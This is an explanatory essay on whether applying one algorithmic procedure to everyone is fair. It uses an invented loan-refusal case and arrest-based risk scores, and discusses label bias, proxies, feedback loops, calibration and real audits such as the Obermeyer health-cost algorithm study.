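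A prediction about a loan can be judged by a standard outside the procedure, because the borrower either repays or doesn't. P would be close to the truth if lending decisions were a case of pure procedural justice, where there is no such standard. The bank never learns whether Ines would have repaid, because it never lent to her, but this is a limit on the bank's knowledge, which it could reduce by making small loans to a random sample of farmers. One might object that nobody can tell in advance exactly who will repay, so the standard should be an applicant's real chance of repaying. That standard is also independent of the model, and Ines meets it because her chance is 0.9.

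A prediction is therefore more like a trial than a bet, and how good a trial procedure is depends partly on how well it finds the truth. Suppose a court made every defendant carry a hot iron and convicted those whose burns became infected. The procedure would be the same for everyone, but we would still call it unfair, because infected burns have nothing to do with guilt.

The manager can draw a better reply from Rawls, who accepts that a properly conducted trial may convict an innocent person without any human being at fault. Perhaps the bank's procedure was also fair and Ines was unlucky. But Rawls attributes such miscarriages of justice to a "fortuitous combination of circumstances", and Ines's refusal was not fortuitous. If she applies again next month with the same kind of account, she will score 0.6 again. Suppose that 1,000 farmers have accounts like hers, that 1,000 salaried applicants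 have an accurate score of 0.9, and that 900 people in each group would repay. The bank lends to all the salaried applicants and none of the farmers, so it wrongly refuses 900 farmers and no salaried applicants.

Lotteries are the best case for judging results by procedure alone. Suppose that 300 applicants are equally likely to repay and the bank has money for 200 loans. If nothing else distinguishes them, there is no fact about which 200 should get the money. A draw gives each of them a two-in-three chance, and the 100 who lose can't object to the result as long as the bank really held the draw. Applicants could object if the bank had used its faulty model to decide who entered, since that would have excluded most farmers. Similarly, Rawls thinks a society can leave the distribution of income and wealth to a pure procedure only if its main political and economic institutions are already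 just.

However, lotteries don't support P over N. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance doesn't systematically disadvantage anyone, so it has no harmful bias on any definition considered so far, and supporters of both claims can call it fair.

### Leventhal's six rules

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria that people might use to judge whether a procedure is fair. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, a study from 1988, defines each of them. The bank's treatment of Ines meets some and not others:

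| Rule | What it requires | The bank and Ines |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | Similar treatment and outcomes across people, over time, or both | Everyone gets the same formula, but equally reliable people get different results |
| **Bias suppression** | The procedure prevents favouritism and other external biases | No officer can help a friend |
| **Accuracy** | The procedure leads to decisions of objectively high quality | Scores for farmers are much too low |
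| **Correctability** | There are opportunities to correct unfair or inaccurate decisions | Met only if she can appeal to someone with the power to change the result |
| **Representation** | People affected by a decision can take part in making it | Met only if she can explain that she is paid once a year |
| **Ethicality** | The process fits general standards of fairness and morality | No obvious breach, apart from the failures above |

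Applying the same procedure to everyone only partly satisfies even the consistency rule, which covers outcomes as well as treatment. It also helps with bias suppression, because an officer without discretion can't play favourites. Whether skewed training data counts as an "external bias" is debatable, but even if the manager is right that it doesn't, the model clearly fails on accuracy, at least for farmers. The rules also support one another. If the bank had let Ines explain her account, a single conversation might have exposed the error.

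The rules sometimes conflict. Tyler mentions an argument from research on sentencing that magistrates can fit a punishment to the individual offender only if they are free to give very different sentences for the same crime. They would have to give up some consistency to make better decisions. This is easier for a bank with a model, which can add features that distinguish more kinds of people and still use one formula for all of them. For instance, a feature for customers who sell a harvest once a year would help Ines without making an exception for her.

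Leventhal's list alone can't show that accuracy is part of fairness. As a defender of P can fairly reply, it describes how people judge procedures, and people may judge them badly. But the example of the court with the hot iron doesn't depend on any list. The court applies one procedure to everyone and is unfair because the procedure is so bad at finding out what it is supposed to find out.

### Whose job is it to make results fair?

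Defenders of P can also reply that, even if society ought to correct unjust results, this may not be the job of the bank or of the people who build its model.

*Biased Algorithms*, a 2019 article by the Oxford philosopher Douglas, develops a view of this kind by contrasting procedural fairness with substantive fairness, which concerns outcomes. A football referee can make a fair decision by applying the rules impartially, whatever the effect on the score. If a referee thinks one team is ahead through pure luck and so gives the other a soft penalty, the decision is procedurally unfair, even if the resulting draw reflects how well the teams played.

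Douglas suggests that designers could focus on making algorithms accurate while regulators, advised by experts and the public, handle substantive fairness. Medicine already works somewhat like this. Doctors look after their own patients, while health funders and policymakers decide how to share resources among patients. In criminal justice, a state could offer rehabilitation to people with high risk scores instead of detaining them for longer.

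The proposal is attractive when a model is accurate and the problem is in the world it describes. A bank can't repair the schools in a poor district, but a government can, and it can also guarantee loans there in the meantime. The proposal does much less for the manager, because designers who aimed for accuracy would have corrected Ines's score themselves, and no regulator can compensate farmers for an error that nobody has found.

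It also matters whether other institutions do their part. Rawls says that when a society's basic institutions already satisfy his principles of justice, it is a mistake to demand that every transaction, viewed in isolation, be just. A defender of P could quote this, but the claim doesn't cover a society that leaves past injustice uncorrected. In that society, the bank can't assume that someone else is dealing with the injustice.

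Douglas's view gives P only limited support, because he thinks that substantive fairness often matters more than procedural fairness. Many people accept presidential pardons, which let some offenders off and not others, and affirmative action, which gives some groups more consideration. Douglas also draws the line between the two kinds of fairness in an unusual place. He counts equal false positive rates as a kind of procedural fairness because they are a feature of the algorithm itself, while Leslie lists them under outcome fairness.

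In an online comment on the article, a reader objects that we often don't know what the right outcomes are. People choose careers for many personal reasons, so an uneven split in a profession may be nobody's fault. The reader adds that referees who are harsher on one team create resentment and destroy trust in the sport. These are good reasons to be wary of choosing an outcome first and then adjusting the procedure to produce it. But the bank can correct its model without deciding how many farmers should have loans. It only needs farmers' scores to match how often they repay.

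A defender of P could instead make the more cautious claim that a system is fair if it applies one procedure to everyone, uses only relevant and permissible inputs, and is reasonably accurate for the different kinds of people it covers. This avoids all the earlier counterexamples. For instance, it doesn't imply that the bank's model was fair, because that model was badly wrong about farmers. The claim is still worth disputing, because it implies that an accurate model is fair even if it puts people at a disadvantage that began with an injustice.

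### Formal definitions of a fair process

Computer scientists have tried to define procedural fairness precisely enough to measure it. In 2018, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed judging a model by its inputs. Under their definition, quoted in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model's process fairness is the share of people who consider each of its features fair to use. If 90 out of 100 people accept the use of income and 80 accept the use of postcode, then between 70 and 80 accept both, so a model that uses these two features has a process fairness between 0.7 and 0.8.

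The definition lets the public decide which inputs are permissible, which is an advantage over blindness. But adding a feature can never raise a model's score, because people have to approve of every feature the model uses. A model with no features gets a perfect score, even if it refuses everyone. The measure therefore only makes sense alongside a measure of accuracy. It probably wouldn't help Ines either, because most people would presumably accept a bank's use of deposit records.

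Wang and colleagues object that a list of features doesn't tell us what a model does with them. They mention a model they trained with race as an input, whose decision process nevertheless showed no clear preference for either racial group. They also point out that surveys are expensive and that different populations may give different answers. They propose to compare the model's reasons instead:

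- **Individual procedural fairness:** if two people have similar features, the model should reach its decisions about them by similar logic. In symbols, d(Φ(xᵢ), Φ(xⱼ)) ≈ 0 whenever the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ is close to 0, where Φ(x) represents the decision logic for a person with features x and d measures how far apart two such representations are.
- **Group procedural fairness:** the same holds when the two people come from different groups, such as a woman and a man.

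Checking whether a model applies the same procedure to everyone differs from comparing its predictions, because a model can reach the same answer in different ways. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. Both get the loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one of them and gives the other more credit for income. The difference still matters, because if both took on the same extra debt and applied again, the model might refuse only one of them.

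To measure such differences, Wang and colleagues mainly use a method called SHAP as a stand-in for Φ. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Suppose the bank's average score is 0.70 and Ines gets 0.60. If the bank knew only her income, the expected score would be 0.80, and if it knew only about the gap in her deposits, it would be 0.56. Her income adds 0.10 if it is considered first, but only 0.04 if the bank already knows about the gap. SHAP takes the average, 0.07. The gap likewise lowers her score by 0.14 or 0.20 depending on the order, for an average of 0.17. The two contributions, +0.07 and −0.17, add up to −0.10, the difference between her score and the average.

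To test for group fairness, the researchers pick 50 people at random from one group and match each with the most similar person in the other group. They then do the same in the opposite direction, which gives 100 pairs. They calculate everyone's SHAP contributions and test statistically whether the two groups' contributions follow different patterns. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none. If the p-value is 0.05 or lower, they call the model procedurally unfair.

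They tested the measure on logistic regression models, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. As they raised the weight on the protected attribute step by step from zero, the p-value fell. Each model applies the same formula to everyone. So by this measure, a uniformly applied rule can fail even at *procedural* fairness, for much the same reason as the rule against group B.

The measure needs pairs of people who really are similar, and a small dataset may not contain them. For a German dataset with only 1,000 records, a model that the researchers had built to be fair got a p-value of 0.525, while similar models for the other eight datasets got values close to 1. The value rose to 0.708 when they looked for matches among all 1,000 records instead of the 200 they had set aside for testing. The measure can also make an unfair model look fair, because a high p-value may only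 mean that the test had too little data to find a difference. With few pairs, it missed some of the unfairness in models that the researchers had deliberately made unfair.

Popoola and Sheppard's more basic objection is that explanations like SHAP's can't certify that a process is fair. SHAP explains a model from the outside, by working out how its output depends on its inputs, and other researchers have shown that someone can build a discriminatory model whose explanations look innocent. An honest bank could still use such explanations to look for problems, but a regulator shouldn't accept a good result as proof of fairness.

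The bank might pass even a flawless version of the test. Suppose the model doesn't take occupation as an input, and a shop assistant who lost her job a year ago has the same bank record as Ines, with one large deposit followed by eleven months of withdrawals. The model gives both women the same score for the same reasons. But eleven months without a deposit is normal in farming, whereas for the shop assistant it is a warning sign. The definition requires a model to use the same reasons for people with similar data, but it doesn't require those reasons to be good. Wang and colleagues found that some models that passed their test still produced unequal results.

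### Why one rule for all is persuasive

MacCoun (2005) reviews three decades of research on law and society and reports that citizens care deeply about how authorities reach decisions, even when the outcome goes against them.

Consistency seemed for a time to be what people cared about most. Tyler cites four studies that compared Leventhal's criteria for fair procedures, and consistency was the most important in all four. One of them separated consistency over time from consistency between people, and participants relied mainly on the latter. In another study, managers and management students recalled times when a supervisor had treated them fairly or unfairly, and consistency was again prominent, along with representation and accuracy.

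In Tyler's own results, by contrast, consistency made no independent contribution to people's judgments of how fair a procedure was. In the spring of 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of Chicago residents and completed 1,575 interviews. The analysis covered the 652 people who had more than superficial contact with the police or courts in the past year. About half had called the police for help, and the rest had been to court or been stopped by the police. They rated how fair the procedures were and answered questions about each possible criterion. Seven criteria contributed independently to their judgments: how hard the authorities tried to be fair, the authorities' honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance to put one's case, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and the absence of bias.

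One possible reason is that people seldom know how others fared. Only a third of those interviewed knew about a relative's, friend's or neighbour's recent experience with the authorities. Refused borrowers usually can't compare their treatment with others' either, since banks don't show customers each other's scores. The survey can't establish what causes people to see a procedure as fair, because someone who already feels well treated may also remember the officials as honest. But it counts against the idea that ordinary people equate a fair procedure with a uniform one.

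People may nevertheless trust an algorithm because they expect it to treat everyone the same way. A borrower who is refused a loan may assume that a computer has no prejudices and applies one formula to everybody, and conclude that it can't have been biased. Both assumptions are true of the bank's model, but it still puts farmers at a disadvantage.

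## How does biased training data make one procedure treat people unequally?

The bank applied the same formula to Ines as to everyone else, but her score was low because of how the bank had obtained that formula. Suppose that 400 past borrowers had accounts like hers, with one large deposit followed by a long gap. 100 were farmers, and 90 of them repaid. The other 300 had lost their jobs, and 150 of them repaid. The model has no data on occupation, so it scores everyone with such an account at the overall repayment rate of 240 out of 400, or 0.6. That score is accurate for the group as a whole, but it is 0.3 too low for the farmers and 0.1 too high for those who had lost their jobs.

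Every record in this story is correct, but a gap between deposits doesn't predict default equally well in both groups. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) say that such a feature lacks "subgroup validity". They also describe feature bias, a related problem in which the records measure the feature itself less accurately for one group. In the United States, for example, police are more likely to arrest members of minorities who commit drug crimes than white people who commit the same crimes. If a Black defendant and a white defendant have sold drugs equally often, the Black defendant has probably been arrested more often. A model that counts drug arrests will then give the Black defendant a higher risk score, although the two are equally risky.

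Adding group membership to the model's data is a fairly simple statistical remedy for both problems. If the bank added occupation, its model would give farmers like Ines 0.9 and the people who had lost their jobs 0.5. Similarly, a model trained with data on defendants' race can learn to give drug arrests less weight for Black defendants. But Corbett-Davies and Goel say this remedy requires accurate records of the outcome that the model learns to predict.

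### Too few farmers

Without a feature that separates farmers from people who had lost their jobs, adding more farmers to the bank's data would only move the error from the first group to the second. Suppose the data had 900 farmers with such accounts instead of 100, and 810 of them repaid. Together with the 150 repayments from people who had lost their jobs, that makes 960 out of 1,200, so everyone with such an account would score 0.8. Ines would get her loan, but so would the people who had lost their jobs. Half of them default, and the bank would lose an average of $200 per loan to them.

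Adding the feature isn't enough either if the bank has data on very few farmers. When a bank estimates a repayment rate p from n borrowers, the random error is typically about √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 0.9, this is about 0.067 with 20 borrowers and 0.0067 with 2,000. An estimate of 0.8 from 20 farmers would not be unusual, while an estimate from 2,000 salaried customers would almost certainly fall between 0.88 and 0.92. The error for farmers could go in either direction, but once the bank has trained the model, the same error affects every farmer who applies. When data on a group is scarce, many learning methods also rely more on the pattern in the whole dataset, which mostly reflects salaried customers.

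A representative sample doesn't prevent this. If one customer in 100 is a farmer, a representative sample of 2,000 customers contains 20 farmers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two demands for fair representation: that the data match the population, and that they contain enough members of each group for equally reliable predictions. To meet the second demand, the bank would need more records of farmers than their share of customers warrants, so it would fail the first. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* that this is worth doing when a group has its own statistical patterns, as farmers do. If features predicted repayment the same way for everybody, the bank could save money by collecting records from whichever customers were easiest to reach.

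Real datasets are often unrepresentative and too small. The Ohio Risk Assessment System, which courts use to judge defendants' risk while they await trial, was built using data from 452 people in Ohio. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that jurisdictions all over the country had adopted it. Street Bump, an app that used the motion of drivers' phones to find damaged roads, was meant to make road repairs fairer. But people in wealthy neighbourhoods were more likely to own smartphones, so the app collected more reports from their streets.

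Small groups also make it harder to tell whether a model is unfair. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that when auditors divide people by race, gender and age at once, the groups shrink and the measured gaps between them become very noisy. Many apparent violations in small groups are due to chance, while a fixed cut-off can miss real disparities in large ones. The size of a group limits how small a disparity the data can reveal. With 20 farmers, the bank might not be able to tell an unfair model from a fair one.

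### Yesterday's decisions as today's labels

So far the label has been accurate, because it records failure to repay, which is what a lender wants to predict. Suppose the bank had instead trained its model on its loan officers' past decisions, labeling each application 1 if an officer approved it and 0 if not.

Suppose a bank assigns loan applications at random to ten officers. For a certain kind of file, eight officers approve 80% of applicants, men and women alike. The other two approve 80% of the men and none of the women. The bank's records will then show approval rates of 80% for men with this kind of file and 64% for women. A model trained on those records that can distinguish men from women, directly or indirectly, will learn scores of 0.80 and 0.64. If the bank lends to applicants who score above 0.7, it will approve every man with such a file and no woman.

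When officers made the decisions, most of these women got their loans because most of them met a fair-minded officer. Once the bank turned its officers' average behaviour into a single rule, two prejudiced officers in ten were enough to shut all of them out. A uniform rule does stop applicants from depending on which officer they happen to get, which is the usual argument for it. But if the rule comes from biased decisions, it also removes the chance of meeting a fair-minded officer, which had protected some of them.

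Sometimes it is harder to see that a label records a human judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who wants reliable staff and uses references from previous employers. If those employers are quicker to call a woman unreliable than a man who misses work just as often, the references look like facts about the workers, and a model trained on them will reproduce the prejudice.

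This is an example of label bias, which occurs when the gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest differs between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning".

### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Label bias can arise even when no one misjudges an individual. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each and live in separate neighbourhoods. In each group, 200 people each commit one offence a year. Police patrol A's neighbourhood more heavily, so they detect 60% of the offences there and 30% in B's. They never arrest an innocent person.

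A court wants to supervise people who are likely to offend. It has no record of undetected offences, so it trains a model on arrests. The model takes neighbourhood as an input but not group, and nothing else in the data helps to predict arrests. The court supervises everyone who scores above 0.10.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 200 | 200 |
| Share of offences detected | 60% | 30% |
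| Arrests | 120 | 60 |
| Score the model learns | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Actual rate of offending | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| People under supervision | 1,000 | 0 |
| Innocent people under supervision | 800 | 0 |
| Offenders without supervision | 0 | 200 |

The court uses one formula and one threshold, and the model isn't given anyone's group. Yet the court supervises everyone in A and nobody in B, although the two groups offend equally often. The court's purpose doesn't require this disparity, because supervising 1,000 people chosen at random from both groups would cover about as many offenders at the same cost. The model therefore has harmful bias on the middle definition.

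Both scores are too low because they leave out undetected offences. If a group offends at rate r and police detect a share d of its offences, the model learns a score of d × r. If the court knew d for each group, it could recover the true rates by dividing each score by d, since 0.12/0.6 and 0.06/0.3 both equal 0.20. But it cannot calculate d from arrest records, which omit undetected offences. The records would be the same if police detected 60% of offences in both neighbourhoods and people in A offended twice as often as people in B. The court could not distinguish these two cases by collecting more arrest data or using a better learning algorithm.

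Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research finding that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences in the United States matches both victims' reports and people's accounts of their own offending. Arrests for violence may therefore be a reasonable label, but drug arrests are a worse one. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, mention a study of Seattle in which the concentration of police in certain places led to more arrests of Black people who delivered drugs than of white people who did the same. The objection to arrest data is thus much stronger for some offences than for others, and a court can reduce the problem by choosing what it predicts.

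### Why the usual check misses it

A careful court would test its model before using it. A common test is calibration within groups, which requires that in every group, people with a score of x have the outcome with frequency x. The court finds that police arrested 12% of the people in A, who all scored 0.12, and 6% of the people in B, who all scored 0.06. The model passes the test, though it is badly wrong about offending in both groups.

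This is no accident of the numbers. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, proved that ordinary training tends to produce calibration within groups even if nobody tries to achieve it. They define a model's calibration gap as the average difference, over everyone it scores, between a person's score and the actual frequency of the label among people in the same group with the same score. If the model measures its error by squared differences, as least squares does, then

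calibration gap ≤ 4√(L − L*),

where L is the model's average squared error and L* is the lowest error that any score could achieve with access to both the features and the group. If the model's error is within 0.0001 of the best possible, for example, the gap can't exceed 0.04. Intuitively, if people in one group had the label more often than their scores implied, the model could reduce its error by raising their scores, and reducing error is what training does.

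The guarantee is only useful if the model gets close to L*, and it may not if group membership matters for the prediction but the features reveal little about it. In Ines's case, the bank's model didn't have occupation as an input, so it was badly calibrated for farmers. A calibration check on farmers would have exposed the error. The court's model has neighbourhood as an input, which reveals group completely, so it reaches L* and its gap is zero. Liu and colleagues also tested their result on real data, including records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that ordinary training gave scores that were close to calibrated for many groups, even when group wasn't an input.

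In the theorem, the label is whatever outcome the model learned to predict. If that outcome is arrest, ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated to arrest, and passing the calibration check is no evidence that the scores are right about crime. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that other measures, such as the false positive rate, also assume that the labels are true, and that papers which admit the labels might be biased rarely measure that bias. Comparing error rates would at least show a difference between A and B, but the court could attribute it to a real difference in offending, and its arrest records would seem to support that explanation.

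*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examines how much label bias would overturn an earlier finding that COMPAS, the court tool ProPublica criticised in 2016, is calibrated by race. That finding used rearrest as the label. At a noise level of only 0.04, some patterns of label error would be enough for COMPAS to fail the calibration test. Nobody knows the actual pattern of errors, so this doesn't show that COMPAS is miscalibrated, but the earlier finding depends on an assumption about the labels that the data can't confirm.

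Chohlas-Wood and colleagues studied biased medical labels using a US health survey that records whether a doctor has ever diagnosed a person with diabetes and also includes a blood test for the condition. They trained a model to predict doctors' diagnoses from age, body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) and race or ethnicity. Then they compared its scores with a more accurate label, which counted people as diabetic if either the blood test or a doctor had found the disease. The scores were too low for every group, and especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably because these patients have less access to doctors and so are less likely to be diagnosed. A clinic that used the scores to decide whom to screen would overlook the same people whose diabetes doctors had already missed.

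The model's predictions were wrong even though its inputs included every patient's race. Adding group membership as an input can correct for a misleading feature but not for a misleading label, because the model then learns the incorrect rate in each group's labels more precisely.

### What makes a feature a proxy?

A defender of blindness might say that the court's model was never truly blind, because neighbourhood was a proxy for group. A proxy is an apparently neutral feature that stands in for a protected attribute. Perhaps the court only needed to remove neighbourhood from the model.

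Proxies are common and hard to remove. According to *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026), postcodes, employment history and spending patterns often act as proxies for race and social background in credit scoring. Even an imperfect proxy can do harm. If 100 members of each group moved to the other neighbourhood and police detection rates in each place stayed the same, the court would still supervise 90% of A and 10% of B.

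Even a surname's place in the alphabet can be a proxy for race. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, calculated from US census data that 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Alphabetical order caused no such harm when a university used it to seat students for an exam, because every hall had the same desks and lighting.

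Removing every feature that is correlated with a protected attribute isn't a realistic option. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that nearly every commonly used feature is correlated with one to some extent, and that some of these features, such as education in hiring, may still be legitimate. So anyone who wants to ban proxies needs to say which correlated features count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts, and they disagree about the court's use of neighbourhood:

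| Account | A feature is a proxy for group if... | Is neighbourhood a proxy here? |
|---|---|---|
| **Statistical fit** | it is strongly correlated with group | Yes, because the groups live apart |
| **Information value** | it predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with group | No, if police target the place; yes, if they target members of A wherever they live |
| **Explanation** | past injustice against the group explains whom the feature picks out | Yes, if housing discrimination put A there |
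| **Intention** | someone uses it in order to select for or against the group | Only if the court chose it for that reason |

Each account has a weakness. The statistical-fit account needs a cut-off, and it is unclear in which direction to measure the fit. Almost all graduates of women's colleges are women, for instance, but most women didn't go to one. The information-value account explains why a ban on using sex should extend to a feature that is useful only as a sign of sex. However, it implies that postcode isn't a proxy for race in lending, because postcodes also carry information about wealth. The explanatory account gives the more intuitive answer about postcodes, but applying it requires knowledge of history that no dataset contains. An account based on intention suits the case of a lender who picks a feature to keep a minority out, but it is little help with a learning algorithm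 that found the feature by itself.

Deciding whether a system has harmful bias may not require choosing between these accounts of what a proxy is. A gap between deposits is a poor proxy for farming, since three-quarters of the people with such gaps had lost their jobs, and it predicts default for reasons unrelated to farming. It still led the bank to refuse farmers who would have repaid. A ban on proxies could allow that feature under every account except, perhaps, a very loose version of statistical fit.

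### When leaving information out makes things worse

Blindness to race and ethnicity can also create errors. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained another diabetes model on the better label but without race or ethnicity. Screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above about 1.5%. The blind model gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, but the actual rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. It gave a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, but the actual rate among similar white patients was 1.3%. Overall, the blind model would have denied screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients despite an expected benefit, and recommended it to about 9% of white patients even though it wasn't expected to be worthwhile for them. A model that included race and ethnicity avoided these errors. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge, however,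 that using race in medicine might encourage the belief that races are inherently different, which is a reason to prefer blindness.

Sex raises the same issue in criminal justice. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. Women who scored seven were about as likely to reoffend as men who scored five. A judge who applied one cut-off to everyone would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

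Danesi and colleagues conclude from such cases that developers should start with every potentially relevant variable, including the sensitive ones. That is sound advice when the label is accurate, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that when the label is inaccurate, more information can make a model worse at what people care about.

Without neighbourhood as an input, the court's model would give everybody the overall arrest rate of 180 in 2,000, or 0.09. That predicts arrest less accurately but offending more accurately. The average squared distance from the true offending rate of 0.20 falls from 0.0130 to 0.0121, and the court no longer treats A and B differently.

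Past arrests make the effect stronger. Suppose two people have three arrests each, one in A's neighbourhood and one in B's. At detection rates of 60% in A and 30% in B, three arrests suggest about five offences in A and about ten in B. The person from A has probably offended less and, if past behaviour is a guide, is less likely to offend again. But that person is more likely to be caught if they do, so a model that predicts arrests may well use neighbourhood to raise their score. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated a population in which arrests depended on both behaviour and neighbourhood. Adding neighbourhood to the model always improved its predictions of arrests, but it worsened predictions of behaviour when neighbourhood had little influence on behaviour.

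Their theorem implies that a developer should drop a feature if, among people who are alike in the model's other features, it goes with a higher chance of the recorded label but a lower chance of the true outcome, or the reverse. The developer can check the feature's relationship to the label in the data, but the true outcome is usually missing, so the decision rests on a theory of how the records came about. Including race improved the diabetes model because the groups' true rates of diabetes differed, as the blood tests confirmed, but including neighbourhood harmed the court's model because the groups differed only in how closely police watched them.

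### Patrols that produce their own evidence

The court's model used existing records, but some systems also influence the records they later learn from. As Corbett-Davies and Goel report, Lum and Isaac argued in 2016 that if police go where a model predicts crime, they may entrench their old patrol patterns, because they are more likely to record crime where they are present.

Suppose the police have 90 patrols to divide between the invented neighbourhoods, A and B, which each have 200 offences a year. Each patrol detects 1% of the offences in its neighbourhood. In the first year, the police send 60 patrols to A and 30 to B, so they record 120 offences in A and 60 in B. They then allocate the next year's patrols in proportion to recorded crime, which again sends 60 to A and 30 to B and produces the same records. However long this continues, the records will show twice as much crime in A,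 although both neighbourhoods have the same number of offences. The records will therefore seem to justify the original imbalance every year, even if it was a historical accident.

A more aggressive policy makes the imbalance grow. If the police move ten patrols each year to whichever neighbourhood had more recorded crime, the numbers develop as follows:

| Year | Patrols in A and B | Recorded offences in A and B | Ratio |
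|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 and 30 | 120 and 60 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 70 and 20 | 140 and 40 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 80 and 10 | 160 and 20 | 8 to 1 |

By the third year, an analyst who looked only at the records would conclude that crime had surged in A and almost disappeared in B, even though actual offending had not changed in either.

These figures are based on the assumptions that police learn about crime only through patrols and that patrols don't deter anyone. Both assumptions are too strong. Victims report many burglaries regardless of where police patrol, so the loop should affect burglary records less than records of drug offences, which usually have no victim to report them. If patrols deter crime, extra patrols in A would reduce offending there and could slow the loop. The police could break the loop by sending some patrols to randomly chosen places, which would give them records that don't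 depend on the model's earlier predictions.

A bank can similarly keep making the same error, because it never learns whether the farmers it refuses would have repaid. The error doesn't grow, but the bank's future records won't correct it.

### Why clean data would not be enough

In 2020, a program that sharpens blurry photographs turned a photo of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, explained the result by writing that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". If bad data were the only source of bias, a developer with accurate labels, good features and enough examples of every group could apply one rule to everyone without worrying about bias.

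Stinson argues that bias can also enter when people choose a problem, design an algorithm, build a model or put it to use. A common design choice is to aim for the highest average accuracy. Suppose that 95% of a system's users belong to a majority, 5% belong to a minority, and the developer has two candidate models:

| | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average over all users |
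|---|---|---|---|
| **Model X** | 96% | 60% | 94.2% |
| **Model Y** | 94% | 90% | 93.8% |

A developer who chooses by average performance will pick model X, which does two percentage points better than the other model for the majority but thirty points worse for the minority. Both models could come from the same flawless data if, for example, the formula is too simple to fit both groups well at once. A more flexible formula might remove the conflict, but choosing the formula is also a design decision.

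A good average is sometimes a reasonable aim. Imagine a bank that can afford two branches along a single road. Five hundred customers live at one end, 500 live ten kilometres along, and ten live at the thirty-kilometre mark. To minimise total travel, the bank puts its branches beside the two large groups, and the ten must travel twenty kilometres. If it gave the ten their own branch, the other 1,000 would have to travel at least five kilometres on average. The ten are at a systematic disadvantage, but the bank can defend its choice. Stinson discusses a standard method for sorting data into clusters that works much like this bank, and a modified version that gives the smaller group its own cluster. Whether a developer should use the modified version depends on what the clusters are for and how much the larger group would lose.

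The grading of British school-leavers in 2020 is harder to defend. Their final exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, and officials used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades to bring them into line with earlier years' results. On average, grades rose at private schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods. Some pupils dropped from an A*, the top grade, to a C and lost their places at elite universities.

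Stinson blames how tightly the model tied each pupil to their school's history, not the data. The records covered every school, standardised exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades, and it was reasonable to consider how a school's teachers had graded in the past. But if a school had never produced an A*, none of its pupils could get one, however good their own work was. If a certain share of a school's pupils had failed in the past, the same share at the bottom of the class would fail again. Under the same formula, a brilliant pupil could get the top grade at a strong school but not at a weak one.

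Whether data is biased can depend on how the system is designed. In the court's case, the arrest records were accurate as records of arrests, but they became biased labels when somebody decided to use them to predict crime. A police force could train the same model on the same records to forecast how many cells it would need next year, and its predictions would be right for both neighbourhoods.

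## What have audits and experiments found when one model was applied to everyone?

The bank and the court are invented examples, but researchers have tested real systems that apply one model to everybody. These tests usually start by looking for a gap between groups. It takes more work to show that biased data caused the gap, and still more to show that it harmed anyone. Most studies stop before showing harm.

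### Sicker patients with the same score

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use commercial software to decide which patients with complex illnesses should get extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The software predicted what a patient's care would cost, and the health system had spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care.

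An audit that compared scores with costs would have missed this because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, the cost predictions were equally good for both groups. The problem appears only when someone compares the scores with a measure of illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same records using different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of those in the top 3% of scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the researchers later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate. It also notes that their findings come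 from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

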